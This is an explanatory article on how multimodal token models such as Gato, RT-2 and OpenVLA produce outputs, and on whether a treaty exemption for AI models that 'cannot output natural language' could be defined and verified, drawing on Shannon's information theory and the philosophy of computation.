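# Any-to-any AI models and the category "cannot output natural language"

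## Exemptions defined by what a model can output, and how token models work

An any-to-any model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that accepts and produces several kinds of signal, called modalities, in many combinations. Modalities include text, images, sound and robot movements. Older AI programs usually produced one kind of output, such as text from a translation program, a label from an image classifier or motor commands from a robot controller. Developers now also build single networks that turn every modality into items from one numbered list and predict the next item, whatever it stands for. The same weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the network's behavior) can then produce a sentence, a picture or the movement of a robot arm.

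The design matters to lawmakers because a rule can sort AI models by the kinds of signal they produce. A class defined this way is an output-modality category. One such category, "models that cannot output natural language", could be exempted from a halt on AI training, so that its developers could continue while work on general models stopped. Whether the exemption would work depends on whether a model's inability to write is permanent or can be changed.

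### The missing test for "narrow"

In September 2026 several major developers backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the pace of frontier AI, as White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. A halt goes further than a slowdown, and its drafters must decide how to treat the many uses of AI that few people fear. For example, a network that finds tumours in scans is trained on the same sort of chips as a chatbot.

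Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a halt article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Their draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. It bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP. Developers must report any other run above 10^22 FLOP beforehand and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. The ban would have covered the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in mid-2025 and took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

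The exemption is in Article IV(4), which lets the treaty's technical agency authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General deems safe. A carve-out can permit a run above 10^24 FLOP under the agency's oversight, or give a smaller run a presumption of approval. The treaty's Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, can veto any carve-out. In the undated version of *Article IV* on the If Anyone Builds It website, the council must instead approve each carve-out by a two-thirds majority. Both versions list activities, and neither defines narrowness by modality. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement describes a similar permission for research in Article VIII, which covers narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation.

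The task a model performs is weak evidence of what kind of network it is. An exemption for self-driving vehicles could cover both a model trained from scratch on camera footage and a large language model further trained to drive.

Other proposals leave the same gap. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, would stop the training of general systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 unless developers can guarantee their safety. It would exempt narrow AI, but it explains the term only with an example, image recognition for diagnosing cancer. The draft text in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* describes general AI as performing at human level on a wide variety of tasks and not being confined to one domain. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the MIRI draft, would restrict research that raises "general-purpose" capabilities. Somebody would still have to judge how broad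 a system's abilities can be before it counts as general. A plan can avoid that judgement by exempting nothing, as in the opening phase described in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, when the whole world temporarily pauses all new training runs.

"Cannot output natural language" could serve as the missing test. None of the MIRI carve-out clause, PauseAI's exemption or the compute-cap draft's definition of general AI uses it. The closest wording from a regulator is in a European guideline, which treats the ability to "generate language" as one sign of a general-purpose model. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies that guideline to a protein model.

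A drafter might exempt models that "cannot output natural language" because this yes-or-no test seems to avoid several difficulties with other ways of limiting AI. An inspector sends the model a request and checks whether it returns words. Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by what the finished model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before the run, so they use FLOP as a proxy. They note that treaties often use numerical caps because a number avoids disputes over wording. LawAI, a legal think tank, observed in comments on a Californian policy report that most characteristics vary by degree, that governments set thresholds for them anyway, and that training compute thresholds may become obsolete as algorithms improve. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the treaty idea, Scher (2025) said that distinguishing benign AI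 from dangerous AI is a difficulty for verification.

There is also a substantive argument for such an exemption. A model that really could not write could not draft software, argue with people or set out a plan for someone else to follow.

A narrow model can still write, though. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes single-domain language models whose builders decide what to leave out of the training data, which queries to refuse and which outputs to prevent. Such a model might be as narrow as a tumour detector, but it would still fail the test for an exemption because it writes. Developers may also design around a definition. Scher and colleagues defined AI so broadly that they worry the definition might cover spellcheckers. They chose this breadth because a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to develop methods that technically fall outside it. A developer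 who wanted to train past 10^24 FLOP would have the same incentive to build a model that technically does not write. How much effort that would take depends on how these models produce output.

### From signals to tokens and back

Language models, and many models that also handle images, sound or movement, work on tokens. A token is an item from a finite numbered list, and the full list a model can produce is its vocabulary. A tokenizer is the procedure that turns a signal into tokens.

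Take an invented robot model with a vocabulary of 58,448 tokens. Numbers 0 to 49,999 stand for pieces of text, 50,000 to 58,191 for patches of image, and 58,192 to 58,447 for movements of a gripper. Each range has its own tokenizer:

- For text, the tokenizer cuts a sentence into common fragments, so that a frequent word is one token and a rare word is several. Looking the numbers up again gives back the same sentence.
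- For images, a small network summarises each patch of the picture as a list of values and finds the closest match among 8,192 learned entries, the codebook. The token is the number of that entry. Some detail disappears, because the entry only approximates the patch.
- For movements, the tokenizer divides a range, from 10 centimetres down to 10 centimetres up, into 256 equal steps of a little under a millimetre.

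An instruction, a very small camera picture and a movement then make one row of eight numbers.

| Position | Token | Range | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 812 | text | "Lift" |
| 2 | 5 | text | "the" |
| 3 | 3,304 | text | "cup" |
| 4 | 50,417 | image | top left of the picture: bare table |
| 5 | 57,020 | image | top right: rim of the cup |
| 6 | 50,417 | image | bottom left: bare table |
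| 7 | 51,966 | image | bottom right: base of the cup |
| 8 | 58,384 | movement | raise the gripper 5 centimetres |

A real picture often takes hundreds of tokens, and a real movement takes several, for instance one per joint. The principle is the same.

To produce the eighth token, the network takes in the first seven. It swaps each number for a long list of values and passes the lists through many layers, where each position can draw on the positions before it. The last layer, the output head, gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. That means 58,448 scores, for words, patches and movements alike. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If z(v) is the score of token v, then

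p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The program that runs the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the row and starts again.

Token models are trained by next-token prediction. The developer feeds in real sequences, and at each position an algorithm compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next, then adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. The arithmetic is the same whether a token represents a word or a movement. What the model tends to produce after a given row of tokens depends on the sequences the developer chose.

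Suppose that after the seventh token only three candidates have scores high enough to matter: "up 5 centimetres" with 4, "up 6 centimetres" with 3, and the word "The" with 1. The formula gives them probabilities of 70.5, 26.0 and 3.5 per cent. The operator then adds an output mask, a run-time rule that forbids certain tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity. Masking all 50,000 text tokens reduces the probability of "The" to zero and raises those of the two movements to 73.1 and 26.9 per cent. The robot can no longer output words, but its weights are unchanged, and the network still computes a score for "The" before the mask discards it. If the operator masks the movements instead, the probability of "The" rises to 100 per cent. Whether a sensible sentence would follow depends on what training left in the weights.

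A developer could go further and delete the text rows from the output head, which is essentially a table with one row of weights for each token. Suppose the robot model has 70 billion weights, with 8,192 in each row of the head. The 50,000 text rows then hold about 410 million weights, less than 0.6 per cent of the total. Without those rows, the model can't score text tokens until somebody adds rows again. The other 99.4 per cent of the weights are unchanged, including whatever the network uses to connect the words "Lift the cup" with the right movement.

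The final component, the decoder, turns tokens into something that a person or machine can use. For text, it is little more than a lookup table. For images, it is usually another network, which generates image patches from codebook entries. For movements, it is the robot's controller. Token 58,384 raises the gripper by five centimetres only because the controller's table pairs that number with that movement.

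Some models produce pictures or movements as continuous values rather than as tokens, using an extra component attached to the token network. Defining what counts as the model takes more care in these cases.

### A model and a system

A model is one set of weights with the network structure that uses them. A system, such as a chat product, is one or more models together with the code around them, including masks, filters, interfaces, and whatever passes one component's output to the next.

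A system and one of its components can differ in whether they output text. In a voice assistant that chains together a speech recogniser, a language model and a speech synthesiser, the language model outputs text, but the customer never sees it. An image generator whose vocabulary has no text tokens can't output text by itself, but if it can draw legible letters, it can be joined to ordinary letter-recognition software to make a system that does.

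Legal texts do not always distinguish a model from a system. California's frontier AI statute, as published on the legal site Counsel Stack, defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A Massachusetts bill, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, uses the same wording. Under this definition, a lawyer could argue that an output mask is part of the model, and that switching the mask on changes what the model can output.

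### Three readings of "cannot output natural language"

Applied to the robot model, "cannot" has at least three meanings, and they differ in what it would take to make the model write.

1. The product reading: the product as offered does not return text.
2. The weights reading: the weights do not hold the ability to produce text.
3. The retraining reading: the ability is absent, and nobody can add it with modest further training.

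An output mask or an interface that displays only pictures is enough to satisfy the product reading. An inspector can check either one in minutes, but the operator, or anyone else who obtains the weights, can remove it just as fast. *The Closing Window* mentions verifying that chips run only approved models as one way to contain dangerous models after they are created. For a masked model, the approval would have to cover the mask as well as the weights, because the same weights without the mask are a different product.

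Under the weights reading, the exemption depends on what the model itself can output, which is hard to prove. A model that produces no text in testing may lack the ability, or the tester may have failed to elicit it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses a comparable rule for software skills, under which coding tokens could make up no more than 5 per cent of the training data and the finished model would have to score below a set threshold on tests of AI research ability. It also concedes that nobody can currently put an upper bound on an AI's capabilities. A language exemption could likewise cap the text in the training data and test the model's writing, and the MIRI draft would already give inspectors supervised access to the data of monitored runs. But the cap would also deny the exemption to models that only need to read, such as a robot that must train on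 plenty of text to follow instructions, even if it never answers.

The evaluations in that proposal would probably include fine-tuning, which is brief extra training meant to draw out hidden abilities. If a model starts to write natural language after fine-tuning, that result alone doesn't show whether the model already had the ability or learned it during the extra training.

Under the retraining reading, that puzzle doesn't matter, because a model that can write after a little training fails either way. The reading needs a figure for "modest", and the MIRI thresholds suggest one. Training runs below 10^22 FLOP require no approval, and Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, could reach that figure in roughly a week. Suppose a developer obtains a carve-out, trains the robot model with 10^24 FLOP, and then uses just under 10^22, one per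 cent as much, to teach it to write. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes 6 FLOP per weight per token, so a model with 70 billion weights could train on about 24 billion tokens, or roughly 18 billion English words. The developer would not have to report any of this extra training unless the carve-out forbade it, which Article IV(4) does not address. Under this treaty, then, a model of that size would satisfy the retraining reading only if it still could not write after training on about 18 billion words.

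## What coding theory says about one output standing for another

All three readings of "cannot output natural language" depend on an inspector being able to tell which outputs are language. In the robot model, 50,000 tokens stand for text and the other 8,448 do not, but symbols that aren't text can still encode it, as when telegraph operators sent English in dots and dashes. If gripper movements can stand for letters in the same way, the model could still output English after a developer deleted every text token.

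### How much text an output can hold

The argument that one output can stand for another goes back to Claude Shannon, the engineer who founded information theory. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), he treated a message as one choice from a set of possible messages and ignored its meaning. He measured the choice in bits, using the base-2 logarithm of the number of equally likely messages. A relay with two stable positions stores one bit. N relays have 2^N joint positions, so they store N bits.

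The same count applies beyond relays to any device that produces symbols with k distinguishable values. A row of n symbols can take k^n forms, so it carries at most n × log2(k) bits. To represent M different texts, the row must be long enough for k^n to reach M. If k is 1, all rows of a given length are identical, so they can't distinguish one text from another. If k is 2 or more, k^n grows without limit as n increases, so some length is always enough. Somebody then writes a table that pairs each text with its own row, and a reader looks up the row to recover the text. Any such pairing works. In one of his proofs, Shannon let the designer assign binary numbers to a channel's symbols "in an arbitrary fashion".

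So any output with at least two distinguishable values can represent any text, given enough symbols. The table shows how many symbols one character takes in the usual computer format of one byte (eight bits).

| Output | Distinguishable values | Bits per symbol | Symbols per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp, on or off | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Joystick action | 18 | 4.17 | 2 |
| Amino acid in a protein | 20 | 4.32 | 2 |
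| Teletype symbol | 32 | 5 | 2 |
| Gripper movement in the robot model | 256 | 8 | 1 |
| Image token from a codebook of 8,192 | 8,192 | 13 | 1 |

The joystick has nine positions, counting the centre, and a button that is either up or down, so there are 18 possible actions. That gives 18 × 18 = 324 possible pairs of actions, and there are 20 × 20 = 400 possible pairs of amino acids. Either set has more than enough pairs to assign a different one to each of the 128 characters in ASCII, the standard code for English letters, digits and punctuation.

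Images can hold far more. Codebooks differ between models, but if an image has 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192, each token carries 13 bits. The image then has room for 13,312 bits, which is 1,664 one-byte characters or about 300 English words.

By the same arithmetic, the robot model can put up to 15.8 bits into each token when it can use its whole vocabulary of 58,448 tokens. An output mask that blocks all text removes 86 per cent of the vocabulary but only 18 per cent of this capacity, because the remaining 8,448 tokens still allow up to 13.0 bits each.

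These figures are maxima, and they assume that the reader never mistakes one symbol for another. Two codebook entries might produce patches too alike to tell apart. Such errors reduce capacity, but it falls to zero only when the symbols received are independent of the symbols sent. In an example of Shannon's, a line carries 1,000 binary symbols a second and 1 in 100 arrives wrong, yet it still conveys 919 bits a second. At any rate below a line's capacity, a suitable code can make errors as rare as the designer likes.

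### Letters that the receiver supplies

One byte per character is more than English needs, because a reader can often guess the next letter. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon had a subject guess passages letter by letter, counting the space as a 27th letter. When the subject could see the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100. From such results Shannon put the information in English between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, and took about one bit as his estimate. At one bit per character, the image of 1,024 tokens would hold about 13,300 characters, or about 2,400 words, eight times as many as at one byte per character.

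The saving depends on what the receiver knows, as another of Shannon's experiments shows. A subject guessed the letters of a 129-letter passage and got 89 right. Shannon replaced each correctly guessed letter with a dash, which left 40 letters. He pointed out that this "reduced text" contains the same information as the original if the receiver has an identical twin of the subject, who will make the same guesses. The twin uses knowledge of English to supply the 89 missing letters. A machine could replace the twin, but it would need the same knowledge.

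A plain table at the receiving end is therefore enough for the 1,664 characters, but the other 11,600 or so need a decoder that can predict English about as well as a person can.

### Room for English and a tendency to write it

Shannon noted that a teletype's five bits per symbol are a maximum, and that the actual rate depends on the source that feeds the machine. He illustrated the difference with a series of artificial sources that all used the same 27 characters. The first picked characters at random and produced "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ". A later one followed the frequencies of three-letter groups in English and produced near-words such as "PONDENOME". The last followed the frequencies with which one English word follows another, and its output included "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". The alphabet, and therefore the capacity, stayed the same, so the output came closer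 to English only because of the statistics built into the sources.

A model that has learned only the statistics of proteins has the capacity to encode English, which depends on how many symbols its output has. It lacks competence in English because it doesn't tend to produce English sequences.

A protein model is extremely unlikely to write English by accident. There are about 10^1,431 strings of 1,000 characters. Shannon showed that a source with H bits per character behaves roughly as if it had only 2^(HN) possible strings of N characters. For English at one bit per character, that makes about 10^301 strings of 1,000 characters. Picking characters at random would therefore produce a passable page about once in 10^1,130 attempts. Amino acids in real proteins are not in random order, but that order did not evolve to spell English under a table that somebody drew up later.

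An exemption for models that "cannot output natural language" therefore can't depend on capacity, because no useful model would qualify. Even a tumour detector that outputs only yes or no can encode one character in every eight scans. An operator could make it spell out a sentence by showing it scans in the right order, though the operator would have composed the sentence.

Capacity does bear on the retraining reading, because it removes one reason for thinking that modest further training could not teach a model to write, namely that the remaining tokens are of the wrong kind. Under the MIRI draft, a developer could train the robot model on 24 billion tokens without approval. That amounts to 18 billion words of ordinary text. If each character takes one gripper movement and a word averages 5.5 characters including the space, it amounts to about 4.3 billion words, roughly a quarter as many.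 It would take an experiment to find out whether a model could learn to write well from 4.3 billion words in such a code.

### Any output, read as any text

So far, the table matching symbols to letters has been simple and fixed before use. Without these restrictions, a reader can find any text in any output. Suppose the robot raises its gripper by five centimetres, and somebody then writes a one-row table in which that movement means the first chapter of a novel. A reader can use the table to decode the movement into the exact chapter, even though the robot did not write any of it.

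Telegraph companies in Shannon's day offered a milder version of this. He mentions their standard greeting telegrams, in which a few numbers stood for a sentence or two. If a book lists 100 greetings of 60 characters each, the sender's choice carries 6.6 bits, while spelling out the greeting at one byte per character would take 480 bits. Because the book supplies the wording, a sender who knows no English can send a fluent greeting.

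Philosophers met the same difficulty when they asked what makes a physical object a computer. One early answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls the simple mapping account, is that an object runs a program if somebody can match its physical states to the program's states so that they follow one another in the right order. This condition is far too easy to meet. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that, under it, every ordinary object runs every finite-state automaton without inputs or outputs, which is a simple kind of program.

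Chalmers (1996) sets out the proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* A rock's exact physical state never repeats, so each of the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 has its own states. A machine that alternates between states A and B must go through a sequence such as ABABABA. If we label the rock's states in minutes one, three, five and seven "A" and its states in the other minutes "B", the rock goes through that sequence too. The same method works for any other sequence because the labels can be chosen to fit it.

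Searle argued in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that some pattern in the movement of a wall's molecules has the same structure as WordStar, a word processor of the time, so the wall is running WordStar under the textbook definition of computation. He concluded more generally that physics alone never makes anything a symbol, and that something is a sentence only relative to an agent or user.

The robot model supports him on that last point. Its text tokens need a decoder just as much as its gripper movements do, so a rule about what a model can write has to specify which decoders count.

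### A decoder fixed in advance and simple enough

Two replies to Putnam and Searle suggest how to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack Copeland objected that Putnam and Searle pick a computation first and then divide up the object to fit it. In a genuine description, the mapping comes first and stays the same while the object operates. The central problem in Copeland's *What is computation?* (1996) is how to separate standard interpretations of a device from nonstandard ones like Putnam's and Searle's.

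Chalmers objected that Putnam's labels cover only what the rock happened to do, whereas a real machine must also do the right thing in circumstances that never arose. The novel-chapter table fails for the same reason, because it has no row for the robot's next movement if someone asks a second question. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* rejected Chalmers's appeal to such circumstances in the debate about minds. But a regulator deciding on an exemption has to consider them, because the regulator wants to know what a model would write if somebody asked.

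Fixing the decoder in advance and varying the questions is still not enough. Chalmers found a loophole in his own first repair. A device with a dial and a record of all its inputs can pass as almost any automaton with the same outward behaviour, since a clever enough mapping can extract the required states from the record. A similar problem arises with language if a robot spells each question back in gripper movements and the decoder contains a chatbot. The decoder was fixed in advance and sees only the movements, but it can print an excellent answer to each question even though the robot only copies the question.

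The second requirement is therefore that the decoder be simple. Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, proposed judging rival interpretations of a physical system by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A decoder containing a chatbot is very long, whereas a table of 128 characters at one byte each takes 128 bytes. That is too few to hold even a modest word list, so any vocabulary and grammar in the text must have come from the model. No method can compute the shortest length in general, but writing a short decoder is enough to show that one exists.

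Counting bits of choice would not reveal the problem, because the number and the greeting in the greeting book both carry 6.6 bits. Shannon proved that a coding device with a finite memory cannot raise the entropy of what passes through it. A newer account of computation, by Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini, requires an object's physical states to carry the same information as the computational states they correspond to (Kersten, 2026, *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*). This requirement excludes the rock, because its exact state also reveals how far the sequence has got. Equal information alone would not exclude the greeting book, which supplies ready-made English.

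Under these requirements, a model can output natural language, relative to a decoder, if the decoder turns the model's output into text that suits varied requests. The decoder must receive only that output and be too simple to supply language itself, and the tester must choose it before the test and keep it unchanged.

"Too simple" is a matter of degree. The robot model's text tokenizer stores 50,000 fragments, many of them whole words, so strictly speaking it supplies the spelling. It doesn't supply the order of the words, which is most of the work of writing. A phrase book supplies some of the order, and the greeting book supplies all of it. A rule would have to limit how long an entry can be, and a limit of one word seems reasonable because ordinary chatbots would then count as the writers of their own text.

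### The verdict for three decoders

The first example is a camera with software that reads printed English, pointed at the output of an image generator. If the generator draws legible sentences on request, the English comes from the generator, and a person could read it without the camera. The software's length is a poor guide to how much of the text it supplies, because it has to be long to recognize letters in many shapes. The relevant measure is how much English the software contains. Some programs use a dictionary to settle doubtful letters and might turn a smudge into a word. Software that adds nothing will return Shannon's random string "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ" letter for letter. If it returns English words instead, it is supplying some of the text.

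When a lookup table turns a model's outputs into text, whether the model wrote that text depends on the table's entries. Suppose a game-playing model has 18 joystick actions, and a table fixed in advance turns each pair of actions into one character. If sensible answers come out, the model deserves the credit because it spelled them. If each action instead stands for a whole sentence, so that "up" prints "I am climbing the ladder to avoid the barrel," the text may be fluent and even apt, but the model has only chosen among 18 sentences written by whoever compiled the table.

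A trained translator network is harder to judge. Suppose a developer trains a second network on English text and recordings of the robot, so that it can turn a series of movements into "The gripper is lifting the cup by its rim." The facts in that sentence may come from the robot model, since a different movement would have produced a different report, but the English comes from the translator. Given random movements, the translator would probably still write grammatical sentences. Fluent reports are therefore no evidence that the robot model can write, although the two networks together make a system that can.

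The result changes again if the developer trains both networks together, so that they develop their own code. The robot model might then compose the answer and the translator only put it into words, or the robot model might pass on a few hints from which the translator composes the answer. The finished text looks the same either way. Because the translator was not fixed in advance, the condition cannot be used to classify the robot model alone, and a regulator would do better to treat the pair as a single model that writes.

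## Gato and robot models that put words and actions in one vocabulary

Several laboratories have built robot models much like the invented one with 58,448 tokens. An early example is Gato, which DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, described in *A Generalist Agent* (2022). DeepMind trained Gato on 604 tasks and used the same 1.2 billion weights for all of them. Of these tasks, 596 were control tasks, such as playing Atari games, following instructions in simulated rooms and stacking blocks with a robot arm. The other eight were collections of text, or of pictures with text.

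### How Gato makes one sequence out of everything

An ordinary tokenizer splits text into fragments from a vocabulary of 32,000, numbered 0 to 31,999. Button presses and other discrete values keep their own numbers, from 0 to 1,023.

Continuous values, such as the angle of a joint or the force of a motor, must first lie between −1 and 1, so the tokenizer uses a logarithmic formula to compress any that fall outside that range. It then divides the range into 1,024 equal bins and adds 32,000 to each value's bin number. A motor command of 0.3 falls in bin 665, so it becomes token 32,665.

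Gato cuts each image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. A small network turns each square into a list of values that goes straight into the main network, without using a codebook to assign the square a token number.

| Signal | Numbers | Did training teach Gato to output it? |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0–31,999 | Yes |
| Button presses and other whole-step values | 0–1,023 | Yes, for actions |
| Continuous values | 32,000–33,023 | Yes for motor commands, no for sensor readings |
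| Image squares | None | No |

The pieces then go into one row. Each time step starts with what the robot or game character observes, followed by a separator and the action. A game picture of 64 by 80 pixels makes 20 squares, so with the separator and one button press, the step takes up 22 positions. Gato can take in 1,024 positions at once, or about 46 such steps.

To run the model, the operator supplies a prompt, such as a recorded demonstration, and the first observation. Gato then produces an action one token at a time. The environment's action specification determines how many tokens make up an action, according to *A Generalist Agent*, DeepMind's web summary of the paper. Software converts the tokens back into a button press or a set of motor commands, the environment returns a new observation, and the cycle repeats.

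### One number with two meanings

The number ranges for text and button presses overlap. Gato's developers shifted the continuous values upwards to keep them separate from text, but did not shift the button presses. Each number from 0 to 1,023 can therefore stand for either a fragment of text or a discrete value, such as a button press.

In the standard list of 18 Atari joystick actions, 5 means "down", while in a caption it means whichever fragment has that number in the text tokenizer's list. Gato reads the token with the same learned values in both cases and scores it with the same row of the output head. Only the context differs, so a 5 moves the joystick down when the sequence so far contains a game picture and a separator, and adds a piece of text when it contains half a caption.

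Masking all the text tokens left the invented robot's gripper unaffected. The same mask on Gato would disable every button press, because button presses share the numbers 0 to 1,023 with text fragments. A mask that permits only those numbers would keep the button presses but leave 1,024 text fragments available. If the buttons are the keys of a computer keyboard, the presses type text anyway. A robot arm's motor commands don't overlap with text, since they need only the numbers 32,000 to 33,023.

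A log of Gato's output numbers is not always enough to tell whether it was writing or playing a game. In those cases, the log would also have to record which program received the numbers.

### What training did not ask for

Gato learned by next-token prediction, with one change. Its developers counted prediction errors only at positions that held text or an action. In symbols, the quantity that training reduces for a row of tokens s(1), s(2), … is

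L = −Σ m(l) · log p(s(l) | s(1), …, s(l−1)),

where m(l) is 1 if the token at position l is text or an action, and 0 otherwise. This is a masked loss. Unlike an output mask, it shapes the weights.

The loss mask m was 0 for both images and sensor readings, so Gato did not learn to produce either. Gato has no tokens for images, so a developer would have to add a codebook, new rows in the output head and an image decoder before it could output them. Joint readings already share tokens with motor commands, so a developer could train Gato further with m set to 1 for those positions, without adding any parts. "Cannot output" can therefore mean either that a model lacks a component or that its training never covered the task.

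Gato's developers trained it to write text, but plain text made up only 6.7 per cent of the training mix. Control tasks made up 85.3 per cent, and the rest was pictures with text.

### Good control, poor conversation

*A Generalist Agent* scores performance on control tasks on a scale where 0 represents random behaviour and 100 represents the expert whose recordings Gato learned from. Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. It matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games and more than doubled it in 11 of them. With a real robot arm, it stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes in 50.2 per cent of attempts, compared with 49.0 per cent for a network designed for that task.

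Gato was much weaker at conversation. The paper describes its replies as often superficial or factually wrong, and in one sample Gato names Marseille as the capital of France. It could also caption pictures, with mixed accuracy.

A wrong answer in good English is still natural language. A rule that classed Gato as unable to output natural language would need a minimum standard of quality. That standard would have to depend on which harm the drafters had in mind, because a model that gives wrong answers such as "Marseille" might still write well enough for spam.

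Suppose a company sold Gato purely as a robot controller. The software would prompt it for motor commands, convert the tokens into forces and show the customer no text. Gato would then fit the category "cannot output natural language" under the product reading but not the weights reading, since the same weights can generate captions and replies given a different prompt.

Gato also fails the retraining reading by a wide margin. Its developers trained it for a million steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 524 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 3.8 × 10^21 FLOP. This is below the MIRI draft's approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP, so anyone could train a second Gato without a carve-out. They could also train the existing one on up to 1.4 trillion tokens of plain text, about 40 times as much text as in its original training.

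An exemption would therefore make no difference to a model of Gato's size, but it would matter for robot models built on a much larger language model.

### Borrowing tokens from a language model

Gato's developers trained it from scratch. A year later, Google DeepMind started with existing models that took pictures and text as input and wrote text, and trained them to move a robot. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) called the result a vision-language-action model, a name now used for the whole class. RT-2 came in versions with 5, 12 and 55 billion weights.

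An RT-2 action is a row of eight whole numbers. One indicates whether the task is finished, six give the change in the hand's position and rotation, and one sets the gripper. Each continuous quantity has 256 bins. The base models had no tokens for these bins, so Brohan and colleagues reassigned existing ones, in two different ways:

- PaLI-X, one of the base models, already had a separate token for every whole number up to 1,000. Bin 128 simply uses the token for "128".
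- PaLM-E, the other, had no such convenient numbers. There the developers overwrote the 256 tokens that the model used least.

The PaLI-X version therefore outputs an action as text, a row of numerals that the robot's software then interprets. Brohan and colleagues stress that language and action tasks share all the network's weights, with no layers used only for actions.

A robot can't execute words, so when the prompt asks for a robot action, RT-2's software permits only valid action tokens. When the prompt is an ordinary question about a picture, the software permits the full range of language. The restriction to action tokens is an output mask in a working system. If the mask were always on, RT-2 would fit the category "cannot output natural language" only under the product reading.

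Brohan and colleagues also used the model's ability to write. They trained one version for a few hundred more steps on examples that put a short plan before the action. In one example, the instruction is "I'm hungry", the plan is to pick a chocolate bar, and eight action numbers follow. They reported that this version could handle more complicated commands, but they had only looked at examples and had not measured the gain. The mask has to be off while such a model writes its plan.

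RT-2 also shows why robot developers want to start from a language model. In tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, it succeeded about twice as often as the next best systems. A 5-billion-weight version trained from scratch did very badly. Mixing the original web data into the robot training worked better than using robot data alone. Brohan and colleagues attribute this to the model forgetting less. An exemption limited to robots that had never been trained on language would exclude the method that worked best in these tests.

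*OpenVLA* (2024) describes a widely available successor with 7 billion weights, built on the language model Llama 2 and trained on 970,000 recorded robot episodes. Llama's tokenizer had only 100 spare tokens, too few for the 256 action bins, so the developers used the PaLM-E method and overwrote the last 256 of its 32,000 tokens, which were the least used. The other 31,744 still represent text, and the output head still scores all of them.

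That does not prove that OpenVLA can still produce text. Its training counted errors only on action tokens, and training on robot data alone can destroy a model's ability to write, as DoNews' *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026) reports of a newer model.

The choice of token can be almost arbitrary. *Actions as Language* (2025) normally has a model write its movements in language. For comparison, the paper also tests a version that replaces the digits 0 to 9 with ten tokens that Gemma 3, an open model from Google, otherwise leaves unused. Digit 0 became token 262,035, digit 9 became token 262,044, and the brackets, commas and minus signs stayed the same. A rule that counted text tokens would treat the two versions differently even if they moved the robot in the same way.

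### Compressed action tokens

One bin per joint per moment works badly for fast, delicate movements. A robot with seven controls that takes 50 commands a second would need 350 tokens for each second of movement. Most would be nearly identical to the ones before, because a hand moves very little in a fiftieth of a second. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025), in *FAST*, trained a small network to draw a smooth curve through four points, and sampled the curve at anything from 25 to 800 moments. The curve was equally complicated each time, but copying the previous token came closer to the right answer as the samples got denser, so the error rose steeply until the network just repeated its first value.

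Their remedy, also called FAST, compresses the movement before the model sees it:

1. Scale each control so that its usual range runs from −1 to 1.
2. Describe the movement of each control as a sum of slow and fast waves, with the discrete cosine transform that JPEG images also use.
3. Round the strength of each wave, so that most of the fast ones become zero.
4. Put the remaining numbers in a row, slowest waves first, and merge combinations that occur often into single tokens.

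The last step uses byte-pair encoding, which many text tokenizers use to merge letters into fragments. With a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, the method let an ordinary next-token model learn tasks such as folding laundry. When trained on 10,000 hours of robot data, the model matched a design that produced continuous values and needed as little as a fifth of the training time.

Pertsch and colleagues chose byte-pair encoding for FAST partly because its fixed list of tokens fits easily into the vocabulary of an existing model. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) describes action tokens as additions to the end of that vocabulary, so no text token has to be removed, which is convenient but awkward for a regulator. The additions are also small. *SCALE* (2026) lists 256 action tokens for OpenVLA, 2,048 for a FAST model and 8,194 for a third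 system. Even 8,194 would be only about 3 per cent of a vocabulary as large as Gemma 3's.

Researchers are still improving such tokenizers, although the main alternative to a shared vocabulary is now very popular. *ActionPiece* (2026) compares half a dozen designs and proposes its own, and *ActionCodec* (2026) cites evidence that discrete action tokens help a model keep its general knowledge and follow instructions.

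### A separate module for movement

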